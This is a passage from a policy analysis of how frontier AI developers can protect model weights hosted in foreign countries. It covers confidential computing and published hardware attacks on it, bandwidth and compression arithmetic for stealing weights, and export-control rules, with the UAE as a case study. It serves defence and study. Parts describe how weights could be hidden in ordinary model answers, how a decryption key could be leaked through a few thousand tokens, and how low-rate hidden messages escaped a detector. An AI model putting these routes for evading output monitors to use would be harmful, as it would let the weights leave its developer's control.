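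Gekker and colleagues report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each called for confidential computing or written it into their plans. Microsoft is working with OpenAI, and Amazon with Anthropic, to bring it into everyday inference. The experts behind the paper ranked it fourth in importance among AI security priorities. Remaining obstacles include the lack of a common attestation standard and the difficulty of investigating an incident on a machine that nobody can look inside.

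### How long it takes to copy two terabytes

A developer can also limit how much data leaves the site. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) gives the logic: if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, whatever the method of attack. (This assumes that nobody carries a drive out of the door.)

A model with two trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up two terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. At a permitted rate of 100 megabits per second, a thief who used the whole connection would need 160,000 seconds, or almost two days, to copy the model.

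Compression shortens the time needed to steal the weights. A thief can compress a model more than a company can, because the company has to keep it fast enough to serve customers, while the thief can accept a slow, costly recovery. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) estimates that thieves could shrink weights stored at two bytes each by a factor of 16 to 100. For one-byte weights, the equivalent range is 8 to 50.

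| Permitted rate | No compression | 8 times smaller | 50 times smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes | 3 minutes | 32 seconds |
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 33 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 1.9 days | 5.6 hours | 53 minutes |
| 10 megabits per second | 19 days | 2.3 days | 9 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 23 days | 3.7 days |

The evidence is stronger for the middle column than for the last. After Brown and colleagues compressed a small model to just over one bit per parameter and briefly retrained it, it scored 54.9% on a general knowledge test, compared with 56.5% for the original. A larger model, compressed to about twice as many bits per parameter and retrained less, fell from 70.5% to 61.2%. The most extreme compression ratios come from measuring how closely a 70-billion-parameter model's compressed weights matched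 the originals, without fully testing whether the model still worked. Nobody has published such tests on a frontier model, so a cautious developer should plan for the middle column and treat the last as a warning.

A site that serves only text can have a much stricter limit on outgoing data than one that also serves images. Brown and colleagues assume that a typical user receives ten pages of text a day, or 240,000 bits, so a million users need an average of 2.8 megabits per second. At that rate, copying the whole model would take 67 days without compression and about eight days in the middle column. If each user also receives one image a day, the average rises to about 142 megabits per second and the uncompressed copy takes 31 hours. However, customers who run coding agents all day receive far more than ten pages of text.

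A careful thief would hide the weights in ordinary answers rather than take over the connection. In Brown and colleagues' example, the thief controls 200,000 accounts, each receiving 240,000 bits of text a day, and can use a tenth of that text to carry stolen data. The model has 1.8 trillion parameters at two bytes each, or 28.8 trillion bits, so the theft takes 6,000 days. Compressing the weights 32 times cuts this to 188 days. If the developer has a 0.1% chance of noticing the theft each day, compression raises the thief's chance of finishing undetected from 0.2% to 83%. The developer therefore needs good monitoring as well as a limit on outgoing data, because the limit's main benefit is to give the developer time to notice.

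### Small secrets and marked copies

Developers can look for data hidden in a model's answers by checking whether the model would really have produced those answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends combining such checks with limits on outgoing data (which it says Anthropic already uses) and a rule that every outgoing message must answer an incoming request.

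*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) tested a check that can run after every answer without false alarms accumulating. The check quickly caught the simpler kind of hidden message on all four models. But some attackers who knew more about how the system generates text and sent only a few hundredths of a bit per token escaped detection for 250 answers.

That rate is far too slow for leaking weights. At 0.03 bits per token, even the 40 gigabytes in the table's last column would take more than ten trillion tokens. But a typical decryption key has only 256 bits, which would fit into about 8,500 tokens, or a dozen pages. The host already has the encrypted file on its territory, so a leaked key would give it the whole model. Limits on outgoing data would not prevent this, so the developer has to make sure that the program that writes answers can never read the key.

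A watermark, a hidden pattern in the weights, can help investigators trace a theft. Brown and colleagues embedded 128 bits recording a copy's location and time, and could still read them after further training, but they did not test whether a thief could deliberately remove the mark. If every site held a differently marked copy, investigators could tell which country a leaked model came from. This would strengthen deterrence, but only if investigators could inspect the stolen copy, which they could not do if an intelligence service ran it on its own computers.

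### The host has the machines in hand

The cloud industry developed confidential computing mainly to protect customers from hackers and nosy administrators. A host government can more easily send an engineer to open the server, and research from 2025 showed that this kind of physical attack can be inexpensive.

Researchers at the Belgian university KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built a device for less than 50 euros that extracted protected data from Intel and AMD servers. The attack, which they called Battering RAM, leaves no trace. They said an attacker might reach the machines through data centre maintenance staff or large-scale government surveillance.

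A month later, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University published *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), an attack that works on newer server memory and breaks the protection on recent Intel and AMD server processors. They put the cost of the equipment at under $1,000, compared with an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for comparable equipment. The attack also requires control of the server's operating system (Schneier, 2025, *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*), but whoever runs the machine already has that.

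The most worrying result for model weights is an attack on attestation. The TEE.fail team extracted the secret used to prove that an Intel processor is genuine, from a machine that Intel's system rated fully up to date, and could then forge attestation reports. They also passed off an Nvidia report from a different computer as their own while their work ran without protection. A host that did the same could send a valid-looking report to the developer's own computer, which would then release the key to an unprotected machine. The researchers did not try this on a frontier model, but they defeated the check that a developer would rely on.

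Intel and AMD do not dispute the findings. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and the Xeon 6 as affected, and repeats that protection against such physical attacks is outside the technology's scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) takes the same position, and AMD plans no fix. Intel (2025) points to a setting on newer chips that adds protection against attacks like Battering RAM, and advises customers to understand how the machines they trust are physically protected.

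A software update cannot solve the problem, because the weakness is in how the processors encrypt memory. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, considers it unrealistic to wait for robust hardware fixes.

Some attacks do not require physical access to the machine. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes extracting the root secret behind attestation on an older AMD server processor using only software. Another team reported that a malicious cloud host could infer sensitive data from Intel's protected machines by watching how they use shared parts of the processor. In *TDXRay* (2026), Intel responds that programmers can prevent this by following its guidance.

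Confidential computing is still worth having because it makes theft much harder for two of the most likely thieves, a foreign hacker working over the network and an administrator with no access to the data hall. It protects much less against a government that controls the building.

### Proof of where a machine stands

Attestation shows which software a chip is running but not where the chip is. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding evidence that the machine belongs to a particular cloud provider. In Sakurai's simpler version, an organisation signs a certificate for the unique identity number of each of its processors, and the developer checks that certificate along with the usual attestation report. The extra check adds about five milliseconds.

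Both designs stop a thief from running the model on his own machine while pretending that the machine is in a data centre, but neither protects against the data centre's operator. Rezabek and colleagues assume that a provider would lose far more in reputation and revenue than it could gain by attacking its own machines. This is reasonable for a cloud company acting freely, but a host government could order the company to cooperate in secret or send its own people into the data centre.

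A developer can improve on this by issuing the certificates itself, which Sakurai's design allows. Its own staff would record each processor when they install it, so the operator could not pass off another machine as an approved one. Somebody could still tamper with an approved machine later, so confidential computing makes physical protection more important even though it reduces reliance on the operator's honesty. The developer needs locked cages, its own cameras and surprise inspections, all of which require the host's cooperation.

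### Secure weight modules

Gekker and colleagues propose a more radical solution, the secure weight module, a sealed device that would store a model's weights and do all the computing that uses them. It would accept requests and return answers, but its hardware would have no command for reading the weights. Banks already protect encryption keys with similar devices, but these are far simpler than an AI chip.

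Today's confidential computing depends on dozens of components, and a flaw in any one of them can expose the weights. A simpler module would have no operating system and only the few instructions that inference needs, so engineers might be able to prove mathematically that parts of it are secure. If sensors detected an attempt to open the case or probe the chip, the module would erase its secrets, so a host that seized it would get the hardware but not the weights.

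Nobody has yet built a tamper-resistant module that can withstand the most capable states. The 2026 agenda cites leading firms' estimates that developing a suitable case would take 18 months to four years, and projects that the full module is several years from production. The existing American standard for tamper-resistant devices was not written to address such attackers. The designers also want the module to reduce performance by less than about 10%, and they need a way to update it without weakening its protection.

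Even a perfect module would leave two problems. First, a customer can train an imitation on the model's answers, which the agenda describes as unsolved for many uses. Second, somebody has to hold the keys that load weights into the module and prove that it is genuine. With present confidential computing, the chip maker holds them by default. A host country that pays for the site may well ask to share control of the keys, and a developer that agreed would lose much of the protection the module had added.

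### Keeping weights in a few verifiable sites

Another approach is to keep weights in fewer places and monitor those closely. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) consider how rival governments could check each other's AI work. To monitor how a model is used, they suggest strong security to keep the weights inside a data centre and close monitoring of the data centre. They warn that existing chips may not be secure against well-resourced states and that most of the technical tools need years of research, but they argue that physical inspection can often substitute for missing technology.

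A 2024 estimate was that a tamper-detecting enclosure around existing chips could be ready for use in under two years. A newer estimate of up to four years suggests that this was optimistic, at least for enclosures meant to resist attacks by states.

A developer could apply the same approach without a treaty. It would keep its best model at a few sites where its own inspectors work permanently, and serve other countries over the network. If each site had a 3% chance of theft, cutting the number of sites from ten to three would lower the chance of at least one theft from 26% to 9%. The developer would lose spare capacity and disappoint governments that want their own data centres.

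*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* tests a possible compromise, in which a weaker model writes the answers but can ask a stronger one yes-or-no questions. The weaker model could be hosted abroad while the stronger one stayed at home behind a very strict data limit. So far the method transfers little of the stronger model's ability, so the host country would mostly be getting the weaker model. On a set of very hard exam questions that Anthropic's large Opus model could answer and its small Haiku model could not, ten replies from Opus let Haiku correct 7.9% of its mistakes, compared with 6.5% when Haiku answered its own questions.

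### What each control relaxes

None of these controls can prevent a power cut or a missile strike, and some make the site easier to shut down. The host can also forbid them. If it bans encryption that the operator cannot remove, the developer may learn of the change through attestation in time to withhold its keys, but it must then choose between accepting the new terms and leaving.

The table shows how far each control reduces the need to rely on the host's laws, intelligence services, staff rules and respect for property.

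| Control | Legal order to the operator | Covert access | Local staff | Seizure of machines | Destruction or power cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted files, keys at home | Helps for stored weights | Helps for stored weights | Helps for stored weights | Helps once the machines are off | No help |
| Attestation and protected chips | Operator cannot simply read the weights, but can let in somebody who tampers | Helps against remote hackers, little against physical attack | Helps against administrators, little against technicians | Helps until somebody tampers with a running machine | No help |
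| Outgoing-data limits | Help only if the developer controls them | Slow down copying over the network | Do not stop a drive leaving by the door | No help | No help |
| Checks on answers | No help | Catch bulk copying, can miss a key | Catch bulk copying, can miss a key | No help | No help |
| Keys that expire | Let the owner withdraw | No help against a copy already made | No help against a copy already made | Help unless tampering came first | Make it worse, since a broken link stops the service |
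| Watermarks | May deter, if the copy surfaces | May deter, if the copy surfaces | May deter, if the copy surfaces | May deter, if the copy surfaces | No help |
| Secure weight module (years away) | Would help greatly | Would help greatly | Would help greatly | Would help greatly | No help |
| A few inspected sites | Fewer governments can give one | Fewer places to attack | Fewer people to recruit | Fewer places to seize | Makes it worse, with fewer spare sites |

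## Combining the criteria into a decision

Technical controls still leave a host government some ways to reach the weights, so someone has to consider the five criteria together and decide what a country may hold. In January 2025, the Biden administration made the first general attempt by a government to do this.

### The AI diffusion rule

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security added model weights to American export controls in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI diffusion rule. The rule required a licence to export the closed weights of any model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. It used the amount of computation as a rough proxy for ability and left room for a better measure. The rule exempted open weights. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best open model, because anyone who might steal one could download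 a better model instead.

The bureau named 18 low-risk destinations besides the United States: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. To qualify, a country needed government measures to stop advanced technology from being diverted to others, and local firms that were likely to use advanced AI in ways Washington considered beneficial. The bureau would refuse licences by default for weights going anywhere else. It reasoned that a single leak could give a terrorist group permanent use of a model, and that nobody could then stop the copies from spreading.

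Neither test concerns what the host might do to the weights. Britain and Australia were on the list despite their broad powers to demand access, and Taiwan was on it despite the threat of a Chinese attack. These choices are consistent with the bureau's main worry, which was diversion to China and other adversaries, but they mean the list can't be read as a list of safe hosts.

The list also mattered less for weights than it seems. An exception, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), let a company headquartered in a listed country send weights to its sites almost anywhere without a licence. The main exclusions were Macau and countries under an American arms embargo, such as China. An American developer could have kept its best model in India, which was not on the list, as long as the site met the security conditions set out in three paragraphs.

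### The storage conditions

Those paragraphs (14, 15 and 18) are in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*, a set of guidelines for data centre companies that wanted approval to import large numbers of chips. Under paragraph 8, the same three paragraphs applied when an approved company stored controlled weights in an unlisted country, and the site's owner or operator had to come from a listed country. The company vetting in the table's first row applied only to companies seeking approval.

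| Area | Main terms |
|---|---|
| Vetting of the company (paragraphs 1–3 and 13) | A record of, or credible plan for, secure operation and respect for human rights; no ties to military or military-intelligence end users; no Chinese or other embargoed-country control or influence; no reliance on advanced chips from those countries |
| Cyber security (14 and 15) | The American government's strictest standard for unclassified cloud services, with a yearly outside assessment; measures against tampering; logs of use; weights on dedicated devices; limits on how fast data can leave through each interface |
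| Physical security (14) | No windows in the server core; a round-the-clock guard patrol, or intrusion sensors with a 15-minute response; procedures to prevent the seizure of chips |
| Personnel (18) | Vetting of everyone with access; sanctions checks for anyone who enters unescorted; exclusion of people who have worked for the government, armed forces or intelligence services of China or another embargoed country; an insider-threat programme |

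The limit on outgoing data is the most precise of these terms. Any interface through which somebody could extract the weights in six months or less had to be narrow, well defined and secured against extraction. Extracting a two-terabyte model in six months requires about 1 megabit per second, so the requirement would cover most interfaces that serve customers. Compressing the weights eightfold would lower the threshold to about 0.13 megabits per second, but the text does not specify whether to allow for compression.

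Other terms have gaps. A 15-minute response is useful only if the barriers hold for about that long, and the supplement sets no minimum delay. The personnel terms would keep out a former Chinese intelligence officer but not a former officer of the host's own service. And a data centre company can write procedures to prevent chips from being seized, but it can't stop the police from taking the chips.

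The conditions therefore address theft by a third state fairly well but hardly address theft by the host. The closest they come to a promise from the host is paragraph 12, which required companies seeking approval for a single country to have an arrangement between their government and the US government. Companies could lose their approval if either government ended the arrangement.

### From non-enforcement to repeal

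The rule never took practical effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind and replace the rule, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that a senior official, Jeffery Kessler, told enforcement staff not to apply it. The department said the rule would have stifled innovation and burdened companies.

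The text nevertheless remained formally in force, and companies had to decide for themselves how much of it to follow. The bureau sent a replacement for White House review in February 2026 but withdrew it in March (Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026)). Supplement No. 10 was still in the federal code on 26 August.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) made the repeal formal on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the new rule removes most of the diffusion rule, including the export classification for model weights. Without that classification, the storage terms apply to no weights, even if some of the supplement's wording survives.

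The November rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres that provide large amounts of computing to companies based in China or other embargoed countries. It also requires one for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is American and the exporter reports the sale. Neither measure replaces the storage conditions, so a developer that wants them now has to write its own.

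### Control by person: the directive of June 2026

The order that led Anthropic to switch off two models in June 2026 used a very different approach. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent the company a private letter requiring a licence for any export of Fable or Mythos, including giving a foreign person access. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer (2026). A second letter, on 26 June, exempted trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5. A third, on 30 June, ended the licence requirement for both models (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026).

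The diffusion rule had controlled where copies of the weights could go. It placed no new restrictions on remote use, and it exempted foreign employees of companies from the United States and the listed countries, so a Canadian engineer at an American developer could have worked with the weights. The first letter, however, barred Canadian customers from using the model remotely.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department had advised since 2009 that remote access to software was not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority.

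Control by person makes some sense for the problem that reportedly prompted the letter, that users might get round the safeguards and use the models for hacking. But it is poorly suited to protecting weights, because a user of any nationality who only sends questions has no quick way to copy a model, while a technician beside the machines may have one. It is also hard to apply without data on users' nationality, whereas a developer always knows which buildings hold its machines. Anthropic later changed its privacy policy so that it could collect nationality data.

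The directive may also have increased the demand for hosting. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) observe that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning or contractual remedy. They recommend that these countries negotiate guarantees of access and gain control over inference, because few can afford to train their own models. For a closed model, that control would mean having a copy on local machines and probably some authority over the keys.

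### Lists, site conditions and case-by-case judgement

The American rules combined three ways of deciding. A **country list** is the easiest to use. Companies know whether a country qualifies before they buy land, the government needs few staff to run it, and no single firm can lobby for special treatment. But a list judges a country's laws, spies and enemies together and usually ignores what the site will do. It can also strain diplomatic relations. The diffusion rule split the European Union by leaving out members such as Poland and Portugal, and Morrison Foerster notes that American partners and allies protested.

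Governments also make lists for particular purposes. The November rule lists five countries because chips sent to them are more likely to end up elsewhere. Exempting American buyers is reasonable for that purpose, since an American company is less likely to pass chips to China. The same exemption would make no sense for weights, because the host's police have the same power over a building no matter who owns it.

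**Site conditions** are more exact than a list of approved countries, because two data centres in the same city can differ enormously. They also let an operator in an unlisted country earn approval by improving. Inspectors can check most of the conditions. But no operator can promise how its government will behave, and inspections can happen only if the host country grants the inspectors visas.

**Case-by-case judgement** can consider all the relevant evidence, including classified intelligence and details of the particular model. It can also attach tailored conditions, or ease the rules for one country, as Washington did for chip exports to the UAE in July 2026. But it can go badly, as it did with the June directive, when the government published neither the order nor its reasons. HSF Kramer expects such letters to make requirements "more volatile". Just Security's *Legal Considerations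 Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) argues that without broader safety rules the department may have no option but one-off private orders. A slower process with published criteria, deadlines and written reasons would avoid many of these problems, though it would still favour companies with good lawyers.

Each design suits a different task. A short list can exclude countries where no safeguards would be enough, such as those that treat the home state as an enemy. Site conditions can set the minimum standard everywhere else, and officials can reserve case-by-case review for the models that would do the most harm if stolen. A developer can follow the same order in its own decisions, but its government should check the result because the developer would bear only part of the harm from a theft.

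### Minimum conditions

The procedure starts with conditions that every host must meet, because they address weaknesses that strengths elsewhere can't make up for. For example, a thick wall doesn't help if the police can arrest a site manager who has the decryption keys.

A minimum condition should be something an inspector can test, and at least a few real countries should be able to meet it. It would be very useful if operators could always tell the owner of the weights about a government demand. But Britain, Australia, China and India all restrict this, so making it a minimum would amount to a ban on most hosting. These five are more realistic:

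1. The developer may keep the decryption keys outside the country, and the law does not oblige the operator to hold a copy.
2. The people and companies that the host can punish do not have permissions that, taken together, give them a usable copy of the weights.
3. The developer's inspectors already have visas and may enter the site unannounced.
4. The developer may withdraw the weights at any time, and the host government has agreed to this in writing.
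5. No company under a hostile state's control runs the site's network or supplies its security equipment.

Even close allies may struggle to meet some of these criteria. Britain could fail the fourth, because a company that challenges a surveillance notice there must not reduce its ability to help the government during the review. A developer would need written assurance from ministers that removing weights does not count as reducing that ability. India does better on the first criterion than its broad statute suggests, because an operator there must decrypt only data that it encrypted itself or has the keys for.

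Fixed thresholds have two drawbacks. A host that narrowly fails one condition gets the same answer as a host that fails all five, and a government can satisfy a condition by passing a law it doesn't intend to obey. The first is tolerable if the list is short and a failed host can apply again. Drills help with the second, because a host that interferes when the developer withdraws a test model shows that its written promise is unreliable.

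The list leaves out missile strikes because they destroy machines rather than expose secrets. The developer can better manage that risk by capping how much capacity it puts in one country.

### A score in yearly chances

An assessor can rank the hosts that meet the minimum conditions by estimating the yearly chance that the weights leak by each route. These estimates are easier to argue about than points out of ten, because nobody can say what a seven means or whether a host with two sevens is riskier than a host with one. The assessor can also compare them with the same estimates for a site at home.

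Take an imaginary host with these chances of compromise each year:

- 0.5% through a legal order
- 0.5% through covert access by an intelligence service
- 1% through staff
- 0.2% through physical entry

The rule of law has no separate entry. Good courts already lower the first figure and perhaps the second, so adding an entry for them would count their effect twice.

If the four risks are independent, the chance of at least one compromise in a year is 1 − (0.995 × 0.995 × 0.99 × 0.998), or about 2.2%. Over five years it is 1 − 0.978⁵, or about 10.5%.

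The next step is to subtract the home baseline. If the same site at home would have a 1.5% chance of theft a year, mostly from insiders and foreign intelligence services, its risk over five years would be 7.3%. If the developer would otherwise build the site at home, the foreign location adds 3.2 percentage points. If the developer would otherwise not build it at all, the foreign site's full 10.5% risk is extra. With one home site already running, the chance of at least one theft rises by about 9.7 points, which is 10.5% multiplied by the 92.7% chance that nobody steals the home copy.

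Changing one input at a time shows which of them matter.

| Case | One year | Five years |
|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | 2.2% | 10.5% |
| Staff risk 3% instead of 1% | 4.2% | 19.1% |
| Staff risk 0.25% instead of 1% | 1.4% | 7.0% |
| No risk of physical entry | 2.0% | 9.6% |
| Home site | 1.5% | 7.3% |

Eliminating break-ins would achieve much less than moving sensitive jobs to the home state. An assessor touring the site might miss this, because fences and guards are the most visible protection.

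The inputs are guesses, because there is no confirmed theft of weights to base them on. If each of the four figures could be three times too high or three times too low, the five-year risk lies anywhere between 3.6% and 28%. The estimates are still useful for comparing hosts, because an assessor who is too pessimistic about staff everywhere will overestimate the risk for every host. People who disagree about a country also have to say which figure they would change.

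### When the risks move together

The four risks are not really independent. If the yearly figures are correct, links between the risks can only lower the total chance of theft. In the extreme case, every other kind of theft happens in a year when an employee also steals the weights, so the chance of any theft in a year is the largest single figure, 1%.

The figures usually come from calm years, and a state that controls the police, the courts and visas can change them all with one decision. If its leaders decide they want the weights, the ministry drafts an order, the intelligence service gets a budget for the operation, and officers visit the technicians' families. The protections weaken at the same time, because the site's guards call police who answer to the same leaders, judges come under pressure to dismiss the developer's case, and inspectors who might have noticed something can't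 get into the country.

Suppose the government turns hostile at the start of the third year and stays that way, and every route becomes ten times more likely. The yearly risk rises from 2.2% to about 20%, and the five-year risk becomes 52% instead of 10.5%. If the assessor gives this scenario a one-in-ten chance, the overall five-year risk is 14.6% (nine-tenths of 10.5% plus one-tenth of 52%). The added risk over the home site is then 7.3 percentage points rather than 3.2.

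The same correction applies to the version with fewer sensitive local jobs. Before accounting for the chance that the host's government turns hostile, the estimated risk there was 7.0%, slightly lower than at home. Including that chance raises it to 10.1%, 2.8 points higher than at home. An assessor who finds a foreign site safer than a domestic one should first check whether the estimate leaves out a change of government.

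Early warning would greatly reduce the risk in this example. A developer that withdrew the weights as soon as the government turned would have faced only the first two years' risk, about 4.3%.

### Limits by workload and capability

The acceptable added risk of theft depends on what the site holds. A rough limit is the extra benefit of hosting there divided by the harm a theft would do. If a foreign site is worth $2 billion more over five years than a home site, and a theft would cost $40 billion, the developer can accept up to 5 percentage points of added risk over those five years. If a theft would cost $400 billion, the limit is 0.5 points. The harm should include damage to people other than the developer.

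| What the site would hold | Limit on added risk over five years | Original host (7.3 points) | With fewer sensitive local jobs (2.8 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A closed model no better than the best open one | Ordinary commercial security is enough | Yes | Yes |
| The current public model, answering customers | 5 points | No | Yes |
| An unreleased model, a version without safeguards, or a training run | 0.5 points | No | No |

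Fine-tuning falls between the last two rows. Supplement No. 10 made similar distinctions. Approved companies could run inference in unlisted countries and fine-tune a controlled model there using up to 25% of its original training computation, but they needed permission to train one.

The gap between a closed model and the best open one is a better guide to the harm from theft than the number of calculations used in training, because it measures what a thief would gain. Woodward and Rogoyski report that British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, in July 2026. Given 41 recent flaws in a browser component, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, which was running its own code on the target, while the most capable closed models averaged about 20 successes. In a simulated company network, it completed the whole attack once in ten attempts,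 compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models.

The testers had switched off the closed models' outer safeguards. The comparison therefore doesn't reflect what ordinary users can do with those models, but it suits this purpose because a thief would also try to remove the safeguards. On these results, a hacker who stole a leading closed model would still have gained a good deal of help that Kimi K3 could not provide. Kimi K3's overall score comes from a single set of tasks, so assessors should consider several kinds of dangerous ability before they set a limit.

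A fixed threshold such as 10²⁶ calculations goes out of date as training gets more efficient. The bureau's exemption for models weaker than the best open one would have covered more models as open models improved. Developers can do something similar by moving a model to the table's first row once an equally capable open model exists.

The final limit is on capacity. Supplement No. 10 allowed an approved company from a listed country to put at most 7% of its AI computing power in any one unlisted country and at most 25% in all unlisted countries combined. An American company also had to keep at least half in the United States. The bureau wanted to keep advanced computing in low-risk places, but a cap like this also reduces the host's bargaining power and the damage from a missile strike.

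### Reassessment and withdrawal

An assessment should expire after a year in any case, and some events should trigger a new one sooner:

- The developer wants to install a more capable model, or to use the site for a new kind of work.
- The host passes a law on surveillance, encryption or data, or declares an emergency.
- The host's leadership changes, or its relations with the home state sharply worsen.
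- The operator, its owners or a major supplier changes.
- An employee in the host country gains permission to fetch keys.
- Researchers publish an attack on the hardware that protects the weights.
- The home state restricts access to the model, which gives the host a new reason to want its own copy.
- Security at home improves, so that the same foreign site now adds more risk.

The developer should withdraw the weights first and investigate afterwards in a few cases, including a refused inspection, a server that fails its remote check without explanation, a missing drive, and a demand for the keys. Waiting for proof is dangerous because a host that has begun to copy the weights also controls much of the evidence. A false alarm only interrupts service for some hours or days.

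Withdrawal should begin in the home state, where the host cannot block it. The developer lets the keys expire and moves customers to other sites. It then cancels every account that local staff could use. Its own employees check the drives against the inventory and watch the operator destroy them. If a drive is missing, the developer should assume that someone else has it.

Anthropic's response in June 2026, when it disabled both models the same day, suggests that a developer can cut off use of a model very quickly. But turning off a service is easier than accounting for every copy of the weights, and the US government was not trying to stop Anthropic. A host government might lock the building, detain the staff or forbid the operator to cooperate. The developer should therefore practise the withdrawal at least once a year, including a version in which nobody at the site responds.

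## The United Arab Emirates judged by the criteria

The UAE is the best-documented country to test the criteria on, because American companies, the US government and the Emirati company G42 have all put some of their terms in writing. It also already holds closed American weights.

### From a stake in G42 to a campus

Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board, according to Semafor's *Microsoft expands in UAE with $15.2B in investment* (2025). The two companies signed an "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement". Despite its name, the agreement binds only the companies, which consulted the American and Emirati governments while drafting it. According to Microsoft (2025), it commits both companies to meet or exceed American standards for cyber and physical security, export controls, data protection and customer checks.

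Smith told Reuters in May 2024 that a later phase of the partnership could bring model weights to the UAE, though he gave no firm date. Microsoft was considering a "vault within a vault", a separate part of the data centre where few people could get near the chips and weights. If G42 broke its promises, Microsoft could impose financial penalties and enforce them through arbitration in London rather than through Emirati courts.

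The five-gigawatt campus followed in May 2025, during President Trump's visit. In return for advanced chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres, according to The Straits Times. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* presented the first gigawatt as a way to help allies get AI "responsibly and securely".

The chips arrived slowly. Microsoft had brought in the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips under licences from the Biden administration, and in September 2025 it got approval for the equivalent of 60,400 more. In November the Commerce Department authorised 35,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell processors for G42 and the Saudi company Humain, provided they met strict security and reporting requirements. Just Security reports that only a "first batch" had reached G42 by July 2026.

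G42 introduced its own monitoring framework in February 2026. Such a framework may help catch customers who misuse chips, but it is weak evidence that weights are safe unless the owner of the weights receives the records directly, because otherwise the company that controls the building is reporting on itself.

### Who runs Stargate UAE, and which weights are in the country

G42 is building Stargate UAE, and OpenAI and Oracle will operate it, according to SoftBank's *Global Tech Alliance Launches Stargate UAE* (2025). The Decoder's *OpenAI and G42 will build massive AI data center in Abu Dhabi* adds that G42 is paying for it. An Emirati company will therefore control the building and its power supply, while American companies run the machines. This is safer for the weights than having an Emirati operator, but the partners have not said publicly who will employ the hardware technicians or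 where the decryption keys will be kept.

Frontier weights are probably not at Stargate UAE yet. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that G42's data centre company, Khazna, has finished the first two buildings (200 megawatts of capacity) and is only now starting to commission them.

Closed weights are almost certainly elsewhere in the country. In August 2026 OpenAI began letting eligible organisations keep inference inside the UAE, which requires a working copy of the model there. At first it offered only GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025. tbreak's *OpenAI UAE inference residency is live* notes that the newer GPT-5.6 models already existed but could not run there. By late October OpenAI had added GPT-5.5 and one GPT-5.6 model, and by late November its *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT* listed the whole GPT-5.6 family.

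The delay before OpenAI offers its newer models in the UAE has shrunk. Within about four months, the company went from offering a fairly old model there to offering GPT-5.6, which is close to the frontier but not its newest. A deliberate delay would be a sensible precaution, since an older model is worth less to a thief, but OpenAI has not said whether that was the reason for the delay.

OpenAI does not name the data centre it uses. Microsoft said in November 2025 that it was using its Emirati GPUs to provide access to models from OpenAI and Anthropic. That suggests Anthropic's weights were in the UAE too, though "access" could mean passing requests on to another country.

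### What the July 2026 rule allows

In July 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security moved the UAE out of two restricted country groups and into Country Group A:5, which includes many of America's closest allies. Countries in that group normally get the most generous exceptions to export licensing. Unusually, advanced chips still need a licence unless the recipient and every end user are on an approved list, according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*.

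| Recipient in the UAE | Advanced chips without a licence | Other sensitive goods under the main A:5 exception |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes |
| G42 and its cloud company, Core42 | Yes, until 6 April 2027 unless the bureau acts | No |
| MGX, an Abu Dhabi AI investor | No, but the bureau intends to review applications favourably | No |
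| Other companies, including other state-owned ones | No | No |

Many accounts overstate what changed. Just Security describes "near-unfettered access" for the government and G42 to the most advanced American AI technology. That is close to true of the government's access to chips, but G42's approval lasts only 270 days, and rules against forbidden uses and users still apply to everyone. Ordinary Emirati companies gained very little. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) concludes that the rule "does not generally ease exports of advanced computing items". Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026) also corrects press reports that controlled goods had become licence-free. It states that the bureau must approve each recipient by name, but the rule approves government agencies as a group.

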